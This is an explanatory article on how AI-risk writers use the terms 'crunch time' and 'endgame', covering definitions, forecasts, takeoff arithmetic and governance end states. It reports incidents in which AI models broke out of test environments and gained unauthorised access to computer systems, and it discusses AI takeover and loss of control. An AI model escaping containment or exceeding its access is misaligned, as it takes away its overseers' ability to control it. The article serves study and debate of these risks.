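# "Crunch time" and "endgame" in AI research: meaning, use and consequences

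## The ideas behind talk of a final period

"Crunch time" and "the endgame" refer to a short, decisive period in the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who build AI systems, and some who work on making them safe, believe this period is near or has already begun. In November 2026 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argued in *Crunch time is now more than ever* that humanity is in deep trouble unless it pulls "the emergency brakes" almost at once. Two months earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, called entering the "endgame" a "hubristic gamble" in a message that NDTV quoted at length in *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*.

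"Crunch time" and "endgame" both came to AI from elsewhere, and their older meanings explain much of what people now take them to imply.

### Crunch and endgame in ordinary use

Merriam-Webster defines *crunch time* as a critical moment, such as the last minutes of a game, that calls for decisive action. Dictionary.com dates the phrase to the late 1970s and adds that the pressure often comes toward the end of an undertaking.

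Software developers, especially video game developers, use the phrase more narrowly. *Video Game Development in a Rush* (2019) describes crunch time as a period of extreme workload, sometimes several weeks long, that typically precedes a final release. Developers commonly work 65 to 80 hours a week during these periods. When studios sold their games on disc, developers had to finish by August to have copies in shops for the holidays. Games are an extreme case, but *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of the research, notes that both academics and practitioners report overruns and overtime as common across the software industry.

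Long hours are easier to justify when the team knows when they will end. With six weeks to go, developers can put off holidays and routine maintenance and recover afterwards. Some studios kept up the same hours for months or years, which developers call a "death march". Core Design, the British studio behind *Tomb Raider*, worked this way through much of the 1990s. Its staff burned out, its later games were worse, and it eventually closed. Nobody has a release date for the AI systems in question, so a person who adopts crunch hours because of an uncertain forecast may be starting a death march.

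"Endgame" comes from chess, where it means the stage after the players have exchanged most of their pieces. This stage requires different skills. The king, which a player shelters for most of the game, becomes an active piece, and pawns gain value because a pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become a queen. Mistakes are also harder to repair. In an ending with only kings and pawns, one error almost always turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. The result is also easier to foresee, and computers have worked out the outcome under best play for every position with seven or fewer pieces.

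Dictionary.com dates the chess term *end game* to the early 1880s and its spread to other activities to the middle of the twentieth century. Merriam-Webster lists the final stage of any action or process as a second meaning of *endgame*. People also use the word for a goal, as when someone asks what a negotiator's endgame is. Writers on AI use it both for the last phase before AI transforms the world and for the stable state that a strategy aims at.

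Chess players have no agreed test for when an endgame begins (the world champion Alexander Alekhine thought nobody could define the moment), and many games finish before reaching one. A player can also reach an endgame that is already lost, where no move will change the result against a perfect opponent. Crunch time is different, because a team works late only if it believes the work can still affect the outcome. Someone who calls the present "crunch time" is therefore claiming that important things are still undecided, while someone who calls it "the endgame" may not be.

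### The terms a reader needs

People who describe a decisive period usually name the event it leads up to, and a common one is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He used it to mean, roughly, AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Transformative AI*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, repeats one of his examples: AI systems that can do everything human scientists do to develop a new technology, without human help.

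The definition is hard to apply because it depends on AI's effect on the world rather than on the abilities of the system. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. Muehlhauser conceded in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. Two people who give different dates for transformative AI may have different events in mind.

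A superintelligence is a single AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including proving theorems and diplomatic negotiation. A chess program that beats the world champion does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to the possible arrival dates of a given AI capability. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, published his in November 2026, and Häggström reproduces them. Shlegeris put the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three, and thought it more likely than not within three years. People in the field would call these "short timelines". Even so, he thought superintelligence would probably not arrive within a year, which is easy to miss when a forecast is shortened to a headline.

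Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Mint reported in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents in which their models broke out of testing environments or gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A model that does this knowing that its developers would object is misaligned in that respect, but the case is less clear if it has misread a badly configured test. Some writers set a higher standard. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in 2019 described the central challenge of advanced AI as aligning machine objectives with human values. An AI that faithfully carried out a developer's cruel instruction would be aligned under the definition used here, but not under Russell's.

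Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of the research. For example, a model might plan the experiments for training its successor, write the code and check the results, and the successor might then do the same for the next model in less time. At the limit, human researchers no longer take part. In a reply to Coxon that NDTV also quoted, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low but said that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

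Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and it is described by how long it takes. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in a passage that Häggström quotes, sketched a very fast one. She supposed that AI already roughly doubles the speed of AI progress, and that reaching this point from a modest speed-up took about a year's worth of progress. If the next doubling of speed needs the same amount of progress, it will take six months. The one after that will take three months, and the next six weeks. The series 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... adds up to 12 months, so on paper capabilities become infinite within a year. Cotra does not think this would actually happen, because software efficiency has a limit, but she expects that limit to be very far above present systems.

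Her result depends on each doubling requiring the same amount of progress as the one before. If each required twice as much, the next doubling would take two years' worth of progress at double speed, or 12 months, and the one after would take four years' worth at quadruple speed, also 12 months. Every doubling would take a year, so the series would never reach an end date. Progress would still be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but it would not all have to fit into a single year.

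### Who the speakers are

The people who talk this way belong to a few overlapping groups. Some work at the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at safety nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. A METR report on Anthropic prompted Häggström's November post. A smaller number are forecasters, the best known of whom work at the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humans irreversibly lose control of AI in late 2027 and die out in 2030. Much of the shared vocabulary developed on internet forums, especially LessWrong, where researchers from all these groups post alongside amateurs.

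This is a small community whose members read one another closely. In the statements that Häggström collected, Cotra, Shlegeris and the AI Futures Project were all responding to the same METR report, and Shlegeris referred his readers to Cotra, whom he called a friend, for an explanation of the modelling. When several of them reach similar conclusions in the same week, an outsider should treat this as several readings of the same evidence rather than as independent confirmation.

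### Date, leverage and conduct

A person who announces crunch time or the endgame is usually making three claims. The first is that the decisive period will start soon or has already started. The second is that an hour of work or a decision in that period will change the outcome more than it would at another time. The third is that people should now behave differently than they otherwise would. Häggström makes all three claims in his post. He holds that recursive self-improvement is much nearer than people had believed, that the outcome depends on what people do right now, and that they should stop or sharply slow AI development.

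The claims are separable, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

In his resignation message, Coxon addressed laboratory researchers who might be tempted to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Someone with that attitude agrees that superintelligence is close but sees no reason to change his behaviour, because he believes nothing he does will alter the result. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon also described a related position, held by researchers who see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

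Someone can believe that the final period will offer unusual leverage without believing that it is close. A civil servant who expects transformative AI in about 2070 might agree that the last few years before it will matter far more than ordinary years, because governments and companies will then make decisions that nobody can reverse. She might still see nothing she ought to do differently in 2026.

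A hypothetical security engineer might accept only the idea about conduct. He wants the laboratories to halt training until they can reliably contain the models they already have, because of the break-ins they disclosed in 2026. He doubts that superintelligence is near, and he doesn't think a safeguard adopted this year is worth more than one adopted ten years from now, so his case for a halt doesn't depend on any forecast about a final period.

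People who agree on the date and on how much present actions matter can also disagree about what to do. Coxon accused Anthropic of understanding the stakes and racing regardless. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) summarised his charge as being that the company believes it is the only responsible laboratory and is therefore trying to get there first. Coxon shares the company's sense of urgency and thinks that what people do now matters a great deal, yet he left the industry and suggested that a temporary ban on improving model capabilities might be necessary. He and the company disagree about which actions can most affect the outcome. If somebody will build superintelligence in any case, it matters most who does so and how carefully, but joining the race removes the chance to agree to wait, if enough people would still do so.

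The claims also need different support. Forecasts and measurements of how fast AI research is moving are evidence about the date, but much weaker evidence about leverage. A claim about leverage needs reasons to think that important decisions will fall close together and that people will still be able to influence them. A very fast takeoff could even reduce leverage by leaving people too little time to act on what they learn.

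How to act also depends on the consequences of being wrong. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above one in ten. A probability of that size can justify expensive precautions by a government or a company even though the event remains unlikely. It is a weaker reason for a student to abandon a degree, because if the final period came fifteen years later, the student alone would bear the loss and might have been more useful with the training.

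## What "crunch time" means and who says it

In 2021 Eli Tyre, a writer on LessWrong, used "crunch time" for the whole of the present century and "final crunch time" for the last few months or years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. He was responding to an argument he sometimes heard, that it is hard to know which alignment work is useful while nobody knows what transformative AI will look like. On this view, once developers have solved most of the hard problems of making AI capable, researchers will be able to experiment on systems much like the ones they need to align, and will quickly see what works. Most alignment work would then happen in the last few years or months.

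Tyre took the claim as a premise without arguing for it, and asked how people in 2021 could best equip whoever would be working at the end. Most of his post lists possible preparations. Other people state the premise with more confidence. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports a saying that most of the relevant safety work "will be done at crunch time" and that present work is marginal. It suggests that people who say this may be short of ideas, but concedes that their reasoning has some logic.

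Tyre said his post was inspired by something Ruby Bloom had written and by an interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He took the phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the earliest writers on AI risk. In a video Q&A with readers from January 2010, Yudkowsky said that it was crunch time for the whole human species. He compared the present to "the hour before the final exam", when students try to study as much as they can. He may not have been the first to apply the phrase to AI, since it was already in common use.

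The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase four years later as the title of the last chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 29*, the final instalment of an online reading group that Katja Grace ran on the book, summarises his argument. A discovery mostly lets people know something sooner than they otherwise would. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, it hardly matters when the answer comes, and later people or machines will be better equipped to find it. Bostrom therefore suggests leaving such questions for later and working on those with a deadline, such as how to make AI safe. He singles out two objectives, strategic analysis and building capacity. The second includes bringing together capable supporters and donors who can respond as new information arrives.

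Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both describing a time for preparation. Tyre borrowed the comparison with an exam, but his final crunch time is the exam itself. Whether someone who accepts that it is crunch time should prepare, or stop preparing and act, therefore depends on which sense they mean.

Tyre noticed that readers were confusing the two. When they later nominated his post for inclusion in a book, he wrote that people who recalled it tended to drop the word "final", and that Yudkowsky's point about the present was getting lost. He considered changing "final crunch time" to "endgame", but thought "crunch time" was closer to the spirit of what he meant, with people frantically trying to understand events and hoping to put together a passable solution. "Crunch time" without "final" is now a common name for the shorter period. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI crunch time*, for example, uses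 it for the time shortly before developers deploy critical models.

### Two definitions

The researcher Rose Hadshar quotes with approval a forum post that defines crunch time by what people should be doing, as the period when it is relatively more important to optimise for direct effects than for "P2B". P2B, a recursive abbreviation of "plan to P2B better", means getting into a position to plan and act more effectively later. For example, a student who takes a machine learning degree so that she can do safety research afterwards is doing P2B, while a researcher who tests a model that a company will release next month is aiming at a direct effect.

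The words "relatively more important" can be read in two ways. On the stronger reading, crunch time begins when an extra hour of direct work is worth more than an extra hour of preparation. On the weaker one, it begins when the balance has shifted towards direct work, even if most people should still be preparing. Whether direct work is the better choice also depends on the person, for reasons unrelated to AI. A researcher a year from retirement has little use for new skills, so she should choose direct work even if transformative AI is fifty years away.

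In Hadshar's own definition, crunch time is a period with an unusually high concentration of important decisions that people can still influence. She considers all decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out. A decision is more important if it has a larger effect on the outcome. Nobody can influence a past decision, and how far someone can influence a future one depends on who they are and whom they can reach (her example is how many steps separate a person from the US President). Hadshar stresses that there may never be such a period.

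Her post gave no examples of such decisions, but a commenter writing after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave more than a dozen. They include releasing a particular model on a particular day, publishing a model's source code, choosing the goal developers train a model to pursue, passing a law, and shutting down a model that behaves badly. One engineer might make the first of these decisions alone. The commenter also counted public taste as a kind of collective decision, because it affects what managers choose.

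### The definition in numbers

Hadshar drew curves rather than writing a formula, but it is not difficult to make her idea exact. Let a decision's importance be the number of percentage points by which it could change the chance of a good outcome. Let its influenceability be the chance that a fixed amount of effort, say a year's work by a small team, changes the decision for the better. The decision's weight is then

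weight = importance × influenceability

and it equals the number of percentage points that the team can expect to gain by working on that decision.

Suppose a company's decision about deploying a model could shift the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, but a team of outsiders has only a 1% chance of changing that decision. The team's expected effect is 0.2 points. A reporting rule might add only 2 points, but if the team has a 20% chance of getting it adopted, the expected effect is 0.4 points. The team should work on the rule, even though the deployment decision is ten times as important.

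The next step is to add up the weights of all the decisions in the period under discussion and find the shortest window that holds a large share of the total. If that window is short, it is crunch time. Hadshar does not say how short the window or how large the share must be. The examples below use arbitrary values of 60% of the weight and 18 months out of ten years.

All three distributions are invented, and each has 100 units of weight over ten years. In the first, 60 units fall within the first 18 months and the other 40 fall evenly over the remaining eight and a half years. In the second, every year has 10 units. The third has three clusters of 30 units, in the first six months of the second, fifth and ninth years, and the other 10 units fall evenly over the rest of the decade.

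| Invented distribution | Units in the heaviest 18 months | Shortest window with 60 units | Is there a crunch time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units in 18 months | 60 | 18 months | Yes |
| 10 units a year | 15 | 6 years | No |
| Three clusters of 30 units | about 31 | almost 3½ years | No single one, but three short ones |

In the first distribution, the 18-month window has 40 units a year and the rest of the decade has fewer than 5. A month inside the window therefore matters as much as eight and a half months outside it.

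The third distribution fails the test, yet decisions come even faster inside each cluster, at 60 units a year. Anyone living through the first cluster could reasonably call it crunch time. But if she assumed it was the only one and used up her savings and health on it, she would have little left when more than two thirds of the weight was still to come.

Whether the second distribution counts as crunch time depends on the period it is compared with. Suppose the other 90 years of the century have only 20 units between them. The decade then holds 100 of the century's 120 units, so it is a crunch time within the century even though there is no crunch time within the decade. Yudkowsky was comparing the present with an even longer period, since he had in mind a future civilisation spanning galaxies. Two people can agree about every decision and its weight and still disagree about whether it is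 crunch time, if one is thinking about the next ten years and the other about all of history.

Adding up weights in this way also treats decisions as independent, which they often are not. If a government bans large training runs in the second year, some deployment decisions in the fourth year will never come up. The importance assigned to the early decision should include such later effects, or a simple sum will miss them.

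### Hard cases

Hadshar's first worry is that concentrated periods might differ so much that they are better considered separately. She contrasts a one-day crunch time with a five-year one.

Suppose that all 60 units fall on the day a company's board votes on whether to deploy a system. That day easily passes the test, but almost nobody could do anything useful on it. People would influence the vote through earlier work, such as a briefing that a director had read the month before or a safety test that an engineer had already built. Hadshar's distribution shows when decisions happen, but the best time to work on them may be well before then. Her definition therefore puts crunch time on the day of the vote, while under the other definition it starts when people should be working on the vote rather than on their own skills, which may be months earlier.

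A five-year window with 60 units would be hard to tell from ordinary years, because any five years out of ten would hold 50 if the units were spread evenly. It would need perhaps 80 or 90 to count as crunch time. Five years is also long enough to complete a two-year degree and use it, so even a real five-year crunch time would leave room for preparation.

She next contrasts a crunch time in which one actor makes one decision with one in which many thousands of actors make many thousands of decisions. The total importance of the decisions could be the same in both. In the first case, access to the person who decides is what matters. In the second, large numbers of people need compatible ideas about what to do, and no single conversation will settle much. It can be hard to know which case applies. One participant in a forum discussion said people tend to assume a company's nominal leaders control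 all its key decisions, when in practice a fairly small group of employees often does.

A third case is a period that only one laboratory knows about. The decisions are as important as they would be if the public knew, but outsiders have less chance of influencing them. A newspaper editor who knew about the period might be able to change the company's plans by printing a story. Hadshar thinks it hardly matters whether there is a concentrated period if nobody is confident enough that it is happening. Influenceability therefore has to mean what a person could achieve given what she knows, which makes the period crunch time for the laboratory's staff but not for everyone else.

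Once the weights depend on the person, people in government and people in laboratories can have crunch times on different dates. A legislature might settle the rules for AI companies in 2027, three years before the companies train the systems those rules cover. An official's most important work would then come around the time of the bill, and a researcher's around the time of the training runs. Hadshar thought individuals were unlikely to differ wildly, but that these two groups might differ a fair amount. She suggested using the term for one domain at a time, for instance for people working on AI governance in Washington. A researcher could then be right to say in 2030 that it was crunch time for her own work, but that wouldn't mean an official should drop everything.

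### Hadshar's case for the concept and against it

Hadshar thought the concept might still be useful if a concentrated period is likely enough. It can help people decide when to switch from improving their position to influencing the outcome. It also lets a speaker refer in two words to a long list of things that have happened and others that will probably follow. And it can help large numbers of people coordinate, which could be very important in some versions of crunch time.

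Readers of Tyre's post had already discussed how the coordination might work. One imagined people with useful skills continuing other work until somebody "officially declared" crunch time, then switching to alignment. Another asked who would declare it and in what situations, and expected that unless this was settled in advance, people would lose far too much of the available time arguing about whether crunch time had begun.

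Her case against the concept is mainly about uncertainty. The important decisions may not fall into a single period, and even if they do, people may not be able to tell when they are in it. She compares a world in which someone's probability that crunch time is happening now jumps from 5% to 65% with a world in which it stays at 48% indefinitely. Only the first world offers a clear moment to change course. She thinks the uncertainty could last because a company may keep the key information private, and because incentives and the strange things AI systems are doing by then may distort people's judgement. Nobody may have worked out beforehand which signs to look for, either.

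This uncertainty especially weakens the argument that the term helps people coordinate. A signal to change course helps a group only if its members recognise it at about the same time, and they will not if only some of them have seen the evidence. Similarly, a colleague who follows the same evidence can work out what the speaker means by the shorthand, but a stranger learns only that something urgent is happening. The term is therefore more useful within a small group that shares a definition than as a message to the public, although some of its most recent uses are addressed to the public.

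### The term in 2025 and 2026

Häggström started his newsletter, *Crunch Time for Humanity*, on 7 November 2025. In *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"*, he wrote that he had long believed the crucial transition was probably decades away. His timelines began to shrink around 2019, and after coming into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, in early 2023, he saw the need to take seriously timelines of years rather than decades. "Crunch time is now", he concluded, and he wrote that humanity may face an extremely rough ride over the next five or ten years. He set out to reach new audiences because he thinks getting AI right requires global coordination, which requires many more people to know how much is at stake.

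His crunch time is thus much shorter than Yudkowsky's and longer than Tyre's final crunch time. It also appears to come in degrees, because a year later Häggström announced that crunch time was now "more than ever". A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post, similarly expected things to get "continuously more crunch-like" as progress accelerates. This idea is coherent, but it does not describe a window. If each month's decisions matter a little more than the previous month's, crunch time has no start date, and it would be true every year that it is crunch time more than ever.

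Ajeya Cotra used the phrase in an interview that the 80,000 Hours podcast published in February 2026. Nathan Labenz, who rebroadcast the interview on his podcast, paraphrases her in The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* as describing a potentially short window in which AI can speed up AI research dramatically but is not yet totally beyond human control. It is also when companies hope to have AI systems help align their successors.

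Cotra defines the window by what AI can do and Hadshar by the decisions people face, so the two periods may not coincide. AI might speed up research enormously at a time when competition left companies with hardly any real choices. Cotra's window would then be open, but there would be little anyone could influence. Governments and companies might also settle the most important questions some years before AI made much difference to research.

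Labenz himself thought crunch time is "arguably here now". He noted that on 5 March, about two weeks after the interview first appeared, Cotra had reported that her January predictions were already starting to come true. He also mentioned the gains of Anthropic's new Mythos model. He advised listeners who had been waiting for AI to get serious to get involved, the change of course that Hadshar thought the concept could signal.

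In January 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum had gone further and declared that it was "way past crunch time already", citing an aggregate of forecasts from three prediction platforms that put the chance of AGI that year at about 10%. The writer evidently meant that an emergency effort should already have started, not that the decisions people could influence were mostly behind them, since the post went on to demand a global pause, which would then have had little point. The writer argued that because AGI could cause human extinction, people should treat the date by which it has a 10% chance of arriving as their deadline, rather than the date by which it has a 50% chance. This version of crunch time depends on how much risk the writer will accept, and would still apply if the important decisions were spread evenly over the years.

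It is possible to ask what a 10% chance would mean under Hadshar's definition. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a year in which AGI arrives has 60 units of weight and any other year has 5. The expected weight of a year with a 10% chance of AGI is

0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5 units

or about twice that of an ordinary year. Someone who was certain that AGI would arrive that year would see twelve times the ordinary weight. Doubling the value of a year's work is a good reason to do more of it, but a weak reason to behave as if the last year had come. The forum writer could reply that a treaty takes years to negotiate, so the work has to be done well before the year in which the world needs it. That reply is sound, although it supports starting early on treaties more than it supports crunch conditions in general. Some commenters also rejected the 10%. One put the chance of AGI by the end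 of 2035 at much less than one in 10,000.

### The objection that the term is too vague

Yudkowsky, Häggström and Labenz made different claims when they announced crunch time in 2010, 2025 and 2026. Yudkowsky could have been right that the human species had entered its last period of study, and Labenz could be right that AI research is now speeding up dramatically. The repeated announcements therefore don't show that each one was a false alarm. They also don't support one another, because they don't describe the same event.

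Speakers disagree about what kind of thing crunch time is, as well as about when it starts. Some define it by the decisions being made, others by a level of AI capability or as a rule about how to spend one's time. A term can be useful without an exact starting point, as "old age" is, but that doesn't resolve the disagreement about meaning. A more precise phrase would help with some of this. One forum writer vaguely remembered the philosopher Will MacAskill suggesting that people forecast "the crucial year", but thought the important decisions could span much more or much less than a year.

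The lack of agreed signs is a more serious problem, and people noticed it early. *Superintelligence 29* quotes Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, as someone who did not think it was crunch time. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might become pressing in hundreds of years, but he saw no way to work productively on either yet. A reader of Grace's post found this somewhat reasonable but argued that overpopulation on Mars would have clear signs, whereas the point at which technical safety work becomes possible might not be obvious and might come too late. The reader suggested that researchers who thought the work premature should name in advance what would change their minds, such as an AI system passing a particular test or experts putting human-level AI a certain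 number of years away.

Some years later, Hadshar had still seen no work on the concrete signs that a concentrated period was beginning. When a reader asked what people would need to forecast to know whether one was coming, she replied that the question was too hard for a section of a blog post and needed a research team.

Cotra's definition comes closest, of those in use, to giving a sign people can check. Researchers can try to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, as METR did at Anthropic in 2026, although someone still has to decide how large a speed-up counts as dramatic. The end of her window is harder to detect, because people might not discover that they had lost control of an AI system until they tried to stop it.

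## What "endgame" means and who says it

Tyre nearly renamed his final crunch time "the endgame". Other writers on AI do use the chess term, but with different meanings: the last phase before AI transforms the world, a safe condition that would follow, or a story about how somebody averts a catastrophe near the end. People at AI companies use it too, according to a researcher who left one in September 2026.

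### The last phase

In 2023 Buck Shlegeris divided the development of AI into an early game, a midgame and an endgame, mainly to plan his own career. In the early game, which he thought ended in 2022, interest in AI was not yet mainstream. In the midgame, interest is mainstream but AGI is not imminent. Companies build systems that they do not expect to be transformative, and alignment researchers are largely practising for later. In the endgame, companies see themselves as building models that will imminently be transformative and that pose an existential risk of takeover, in which AI systems permanently seize control from humans. Steven Byrnes uses the word in the same way in his phrase "endgame safety", which refers to safety work done in the last stretch before AGI.

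Shlegeris decided to plan for four more years of midgame (shorter than his median estimate) and then three years of endgame (about what he expected). Taken literally, this means the endgame would start in 2027 and the world would be changed beyond recognition in 2030. He intended to do substantially different work once the endgame began.

His criterion depends on what the companies believe, and they could be wrong. A company might spend three years convinced that its next model will transform the economy, and then find that it doesn't. It might also train a transformative model while expecting an ordinary product.

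The wording also leaves open whether the companies must recognise the takeover risk or whether their models only have to pose it. In the message that NDTV quoted, Jacob Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand them well. If he is right and recognition is required, Anthropic could be in the endgame while a competitor building similar systems is not.

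LessWrong user William_S suggested a different marker. His remark that AI was "still in the mid-game" prompted a 2024 discussion, *What distinguishes “early”, “mid” and “end” games?* He said there that the midgame began when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out and companies rushed to get in. He expected many of them to drop out as training costs rose, much as chess players trade off pieces. The endgame, in his view, would come when AI systems themselves "start becoming real players".

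He did not say what makes an AI system a player. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests had consequences outside the laboratory. However, *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given, which would make them more like pieces than players.

The LessWrong discussion began with strategy board games, in which players first invest in an economy, then stop investing and spend what they have on victory points. On this view, the endgame starts when the game will end before a new investment returns what was put into it. This is nearly the same as defining crunch time by the switch from preparation to direct work.

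One participant gave a more general account, in which a new phase begins when one priority overtakes another. In backgammon, landing on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the start, so players spend most of the game attacking and defending. But players can only move their own pieces forward. Once the two sides have passed each other, they can no longer interact, and the rest of the game is a race. The participant recalled that developers of early backgammon programs found it easier to train separate neural networks for different phases than one network for the whole game. The programs then made bad moves near the boundary between phases, so the developers had to blend the networks' outputs there.

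The same participant doubted that backgammon reveals much about other games, since each has its own transitions. Someone who announces an AI endgame should therefore be able to say which two priorities have changed places. Shlegeris could, since he thought that people in the endgame should mostly apply alignment techniques that already look usable and not count on having time for fundamentally new ones.

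Two objections in the discussion apply to any division into phases. The first is that if activity in AI doubles every year, each year has more than all the earlier years combined, so every year looks like the great transition to the people living through it. The second is that life, unlike a game, continues. One participant wrote that surviving the arrival of AGI may be a game with an end, but thriving afterwards is not. Another described his habit of ruthlessly sacrificing infrastructure for short-term advantage late in a game, and thought it mostly came from playing games with a fixed end. A safety organisation that exhausted its staff and savings in the same way would have a problem if the endgame lasted longer than planned or if work remained afterwards.

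### The condition a strategy aims at

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, uses "endgame" to mean a condition that people would try to reach and then maintain. Its post on the subject opens with chess champion José Raúl Capablanca's advice to study endings first, because a player can master endings on their own but can understand openings only in relation to endings. The group defines an AI governance endgame as "existential security", a state in which the risk of AI destroying humanity or permanently ruining its prospects is negligible and stays so, either forever or until people have had time to plan the future carefully. It calls an endgame plus a strategy for reaching it a "theory of victory", a term from warfare.

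The authors say an endgame must keep the risk very low for a very long time and leave humanity's options open instead of fixing a bad or mediocre future in place. They say a strategy for reaching it must be plausible and give people something to do, and should hold up under different assumptions about timelines and takeoff. Hoping that AI development hits an unforeseen technical barrier doesn't qualify, because it gives people nothing to do.

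The group wants the risk to be negligible because even a small risk adds up. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* in every year, the expected time until one happens is 1/*p* years, and the chance of at least one within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Risk per year | Expected time to catastrophe | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 63% |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | about 10% |
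| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 1% |

Convergence Analysis gives "several hundreds or thousands of years" as an example of a sufficient expected time until catastrophe. If the expected time is 500 years, the chance of catastrophe in the first century is still 18%, which few people would call negligible. One writer on AI scenarios argued that the yearly risk should keep falling instead of settling at a low level. If it began at 1% and fell by a tenth every year, the total risk over all time would be just under 10%. A reader replied that a constant risk would also be enough if it were so low that the expected time was many millions of years.

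The group discusses three candidates for the end state and does not choose between them. One is a moratorium, an international agreement that keeps anyone from developing AI beyond a set threshold. It would preserve options, because humanity could lift it once reliable safeguards existed. But it would require unprecedented coordination and tight control over access to computing power, and every participant would have a reason to cheat, because advanced AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage and large economic and medical benefits.

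Another candidate is an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, with the power to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The first developer might set it up alone, or several might set it up together. This would solve the enforcement problem, but any mistake in its construction might be permanent. The authors consider a leviathan not worth attempting if the first transformative system is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed. If the two failures are equally bad, they should instead compare the risk of bad goals with the chance that the moratorium fails. Suppose the system has a 30% chance of pursuing bad goals and a moratorium has a 20% chance of succeeding. Their rule rejects the leviathan, although it would work 70% of the time and the moratorium only 20%.

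The last candidate is defensive acceleration, in which governments and developers use AI to advance protective technologies so that defence stays ahead of attack. Examples include computer security and defence against pandemics. Some technologies would have to wait, but none would be off limits permanently. Private companies have weak incentives to develop technologies in this order, and people can't always tell beforehand whether a technology will mainly help attackers or defenders. One reader objected that attackers always have the advantage in software.

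Similar proposals followed the invention of nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein and Edward Teller called for a world government. Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm. Neither happened, and deterrence does not qualify as an endgame in this sense because it relies on leaders behaving rationally. Yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the world can go for decades without either an end state or a catastrophe. That record is only modest reassurance because, as the table shows, even a risk of 1% a year would leave a 45% chance of getting through 80 years unharmed.

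In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues cover similar ground without relying on the term "endgame". They judge strategies against three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war over AI competition, and the concentration of power in a small group. A leviathan that obeyed its makers perfectly would remove the danger of misaligned takeover but might well concentrate power in its makers' hands.

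### Stories of how someone averts the catastrophe

In 2022 Ivan Vendrov used "endgame" for the last events in a chain. He imagined a company called Magma that develops a transformative AI system, checks it, deploys it gradually and monitors it, but the system is unsafe and causes a catastrophe. Vendrov then asked what a reader of his post could have done to change the outcome. He recommended working backwards, because all successful projects share the same first steps, such as talking to experts and recruiting people.

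In one of his stories, there are two ways to build transformative AI, one safe and one unsafe. The safe method needs twice as much computing power for the same performance, so companies would normally choose the unsafe one. Each method has ten undiscovered improvements, each of which halves the computing power required. A small group of researchers finds two of them for the safe method, which now needs half as much computing power as the unsafe method. Almost everyone switches to the safe method and finds its remaining improvements, and the unsafe method falls further behind. When Magma builds its system, perhaps decades later, it uses the safe method.

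The story depends on Vendrov's assumption that an improvement to one method doesn't help the other. If every discovery worked for both, the unsafe method would always need half as much computing power as the safe one, and no burst of research would change that. Timing also matters, because two discoveries are enough only while researchers have made few or none for the unsafe method.

In another story, somebody explains safety ideas to machine learning researchers in terms they find convincing, and the researchers come to prefer employers that commit firmly to safe deployment. Research talent is Magma's scarcest resource, so the company has to make a strong and enforceable commitment, which prevents the catastrophe. Employees would have less leverage if AI systems took over much of the research, since Magma would then need fewer human researchers.

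Participants in the discussion of Vendrov's post disagreed about how long companies could delay a deployment. One thought the leading laboratories could hold out for at least a few months, and more likely several years, before shareholders or new competitors forced them to deploy. Another expected commercial incentives to force deployment much sooner. The employee story is far more plausible if the first participant is right, because a commitment is of little use if commercial pressure prevents the company from keeping it.

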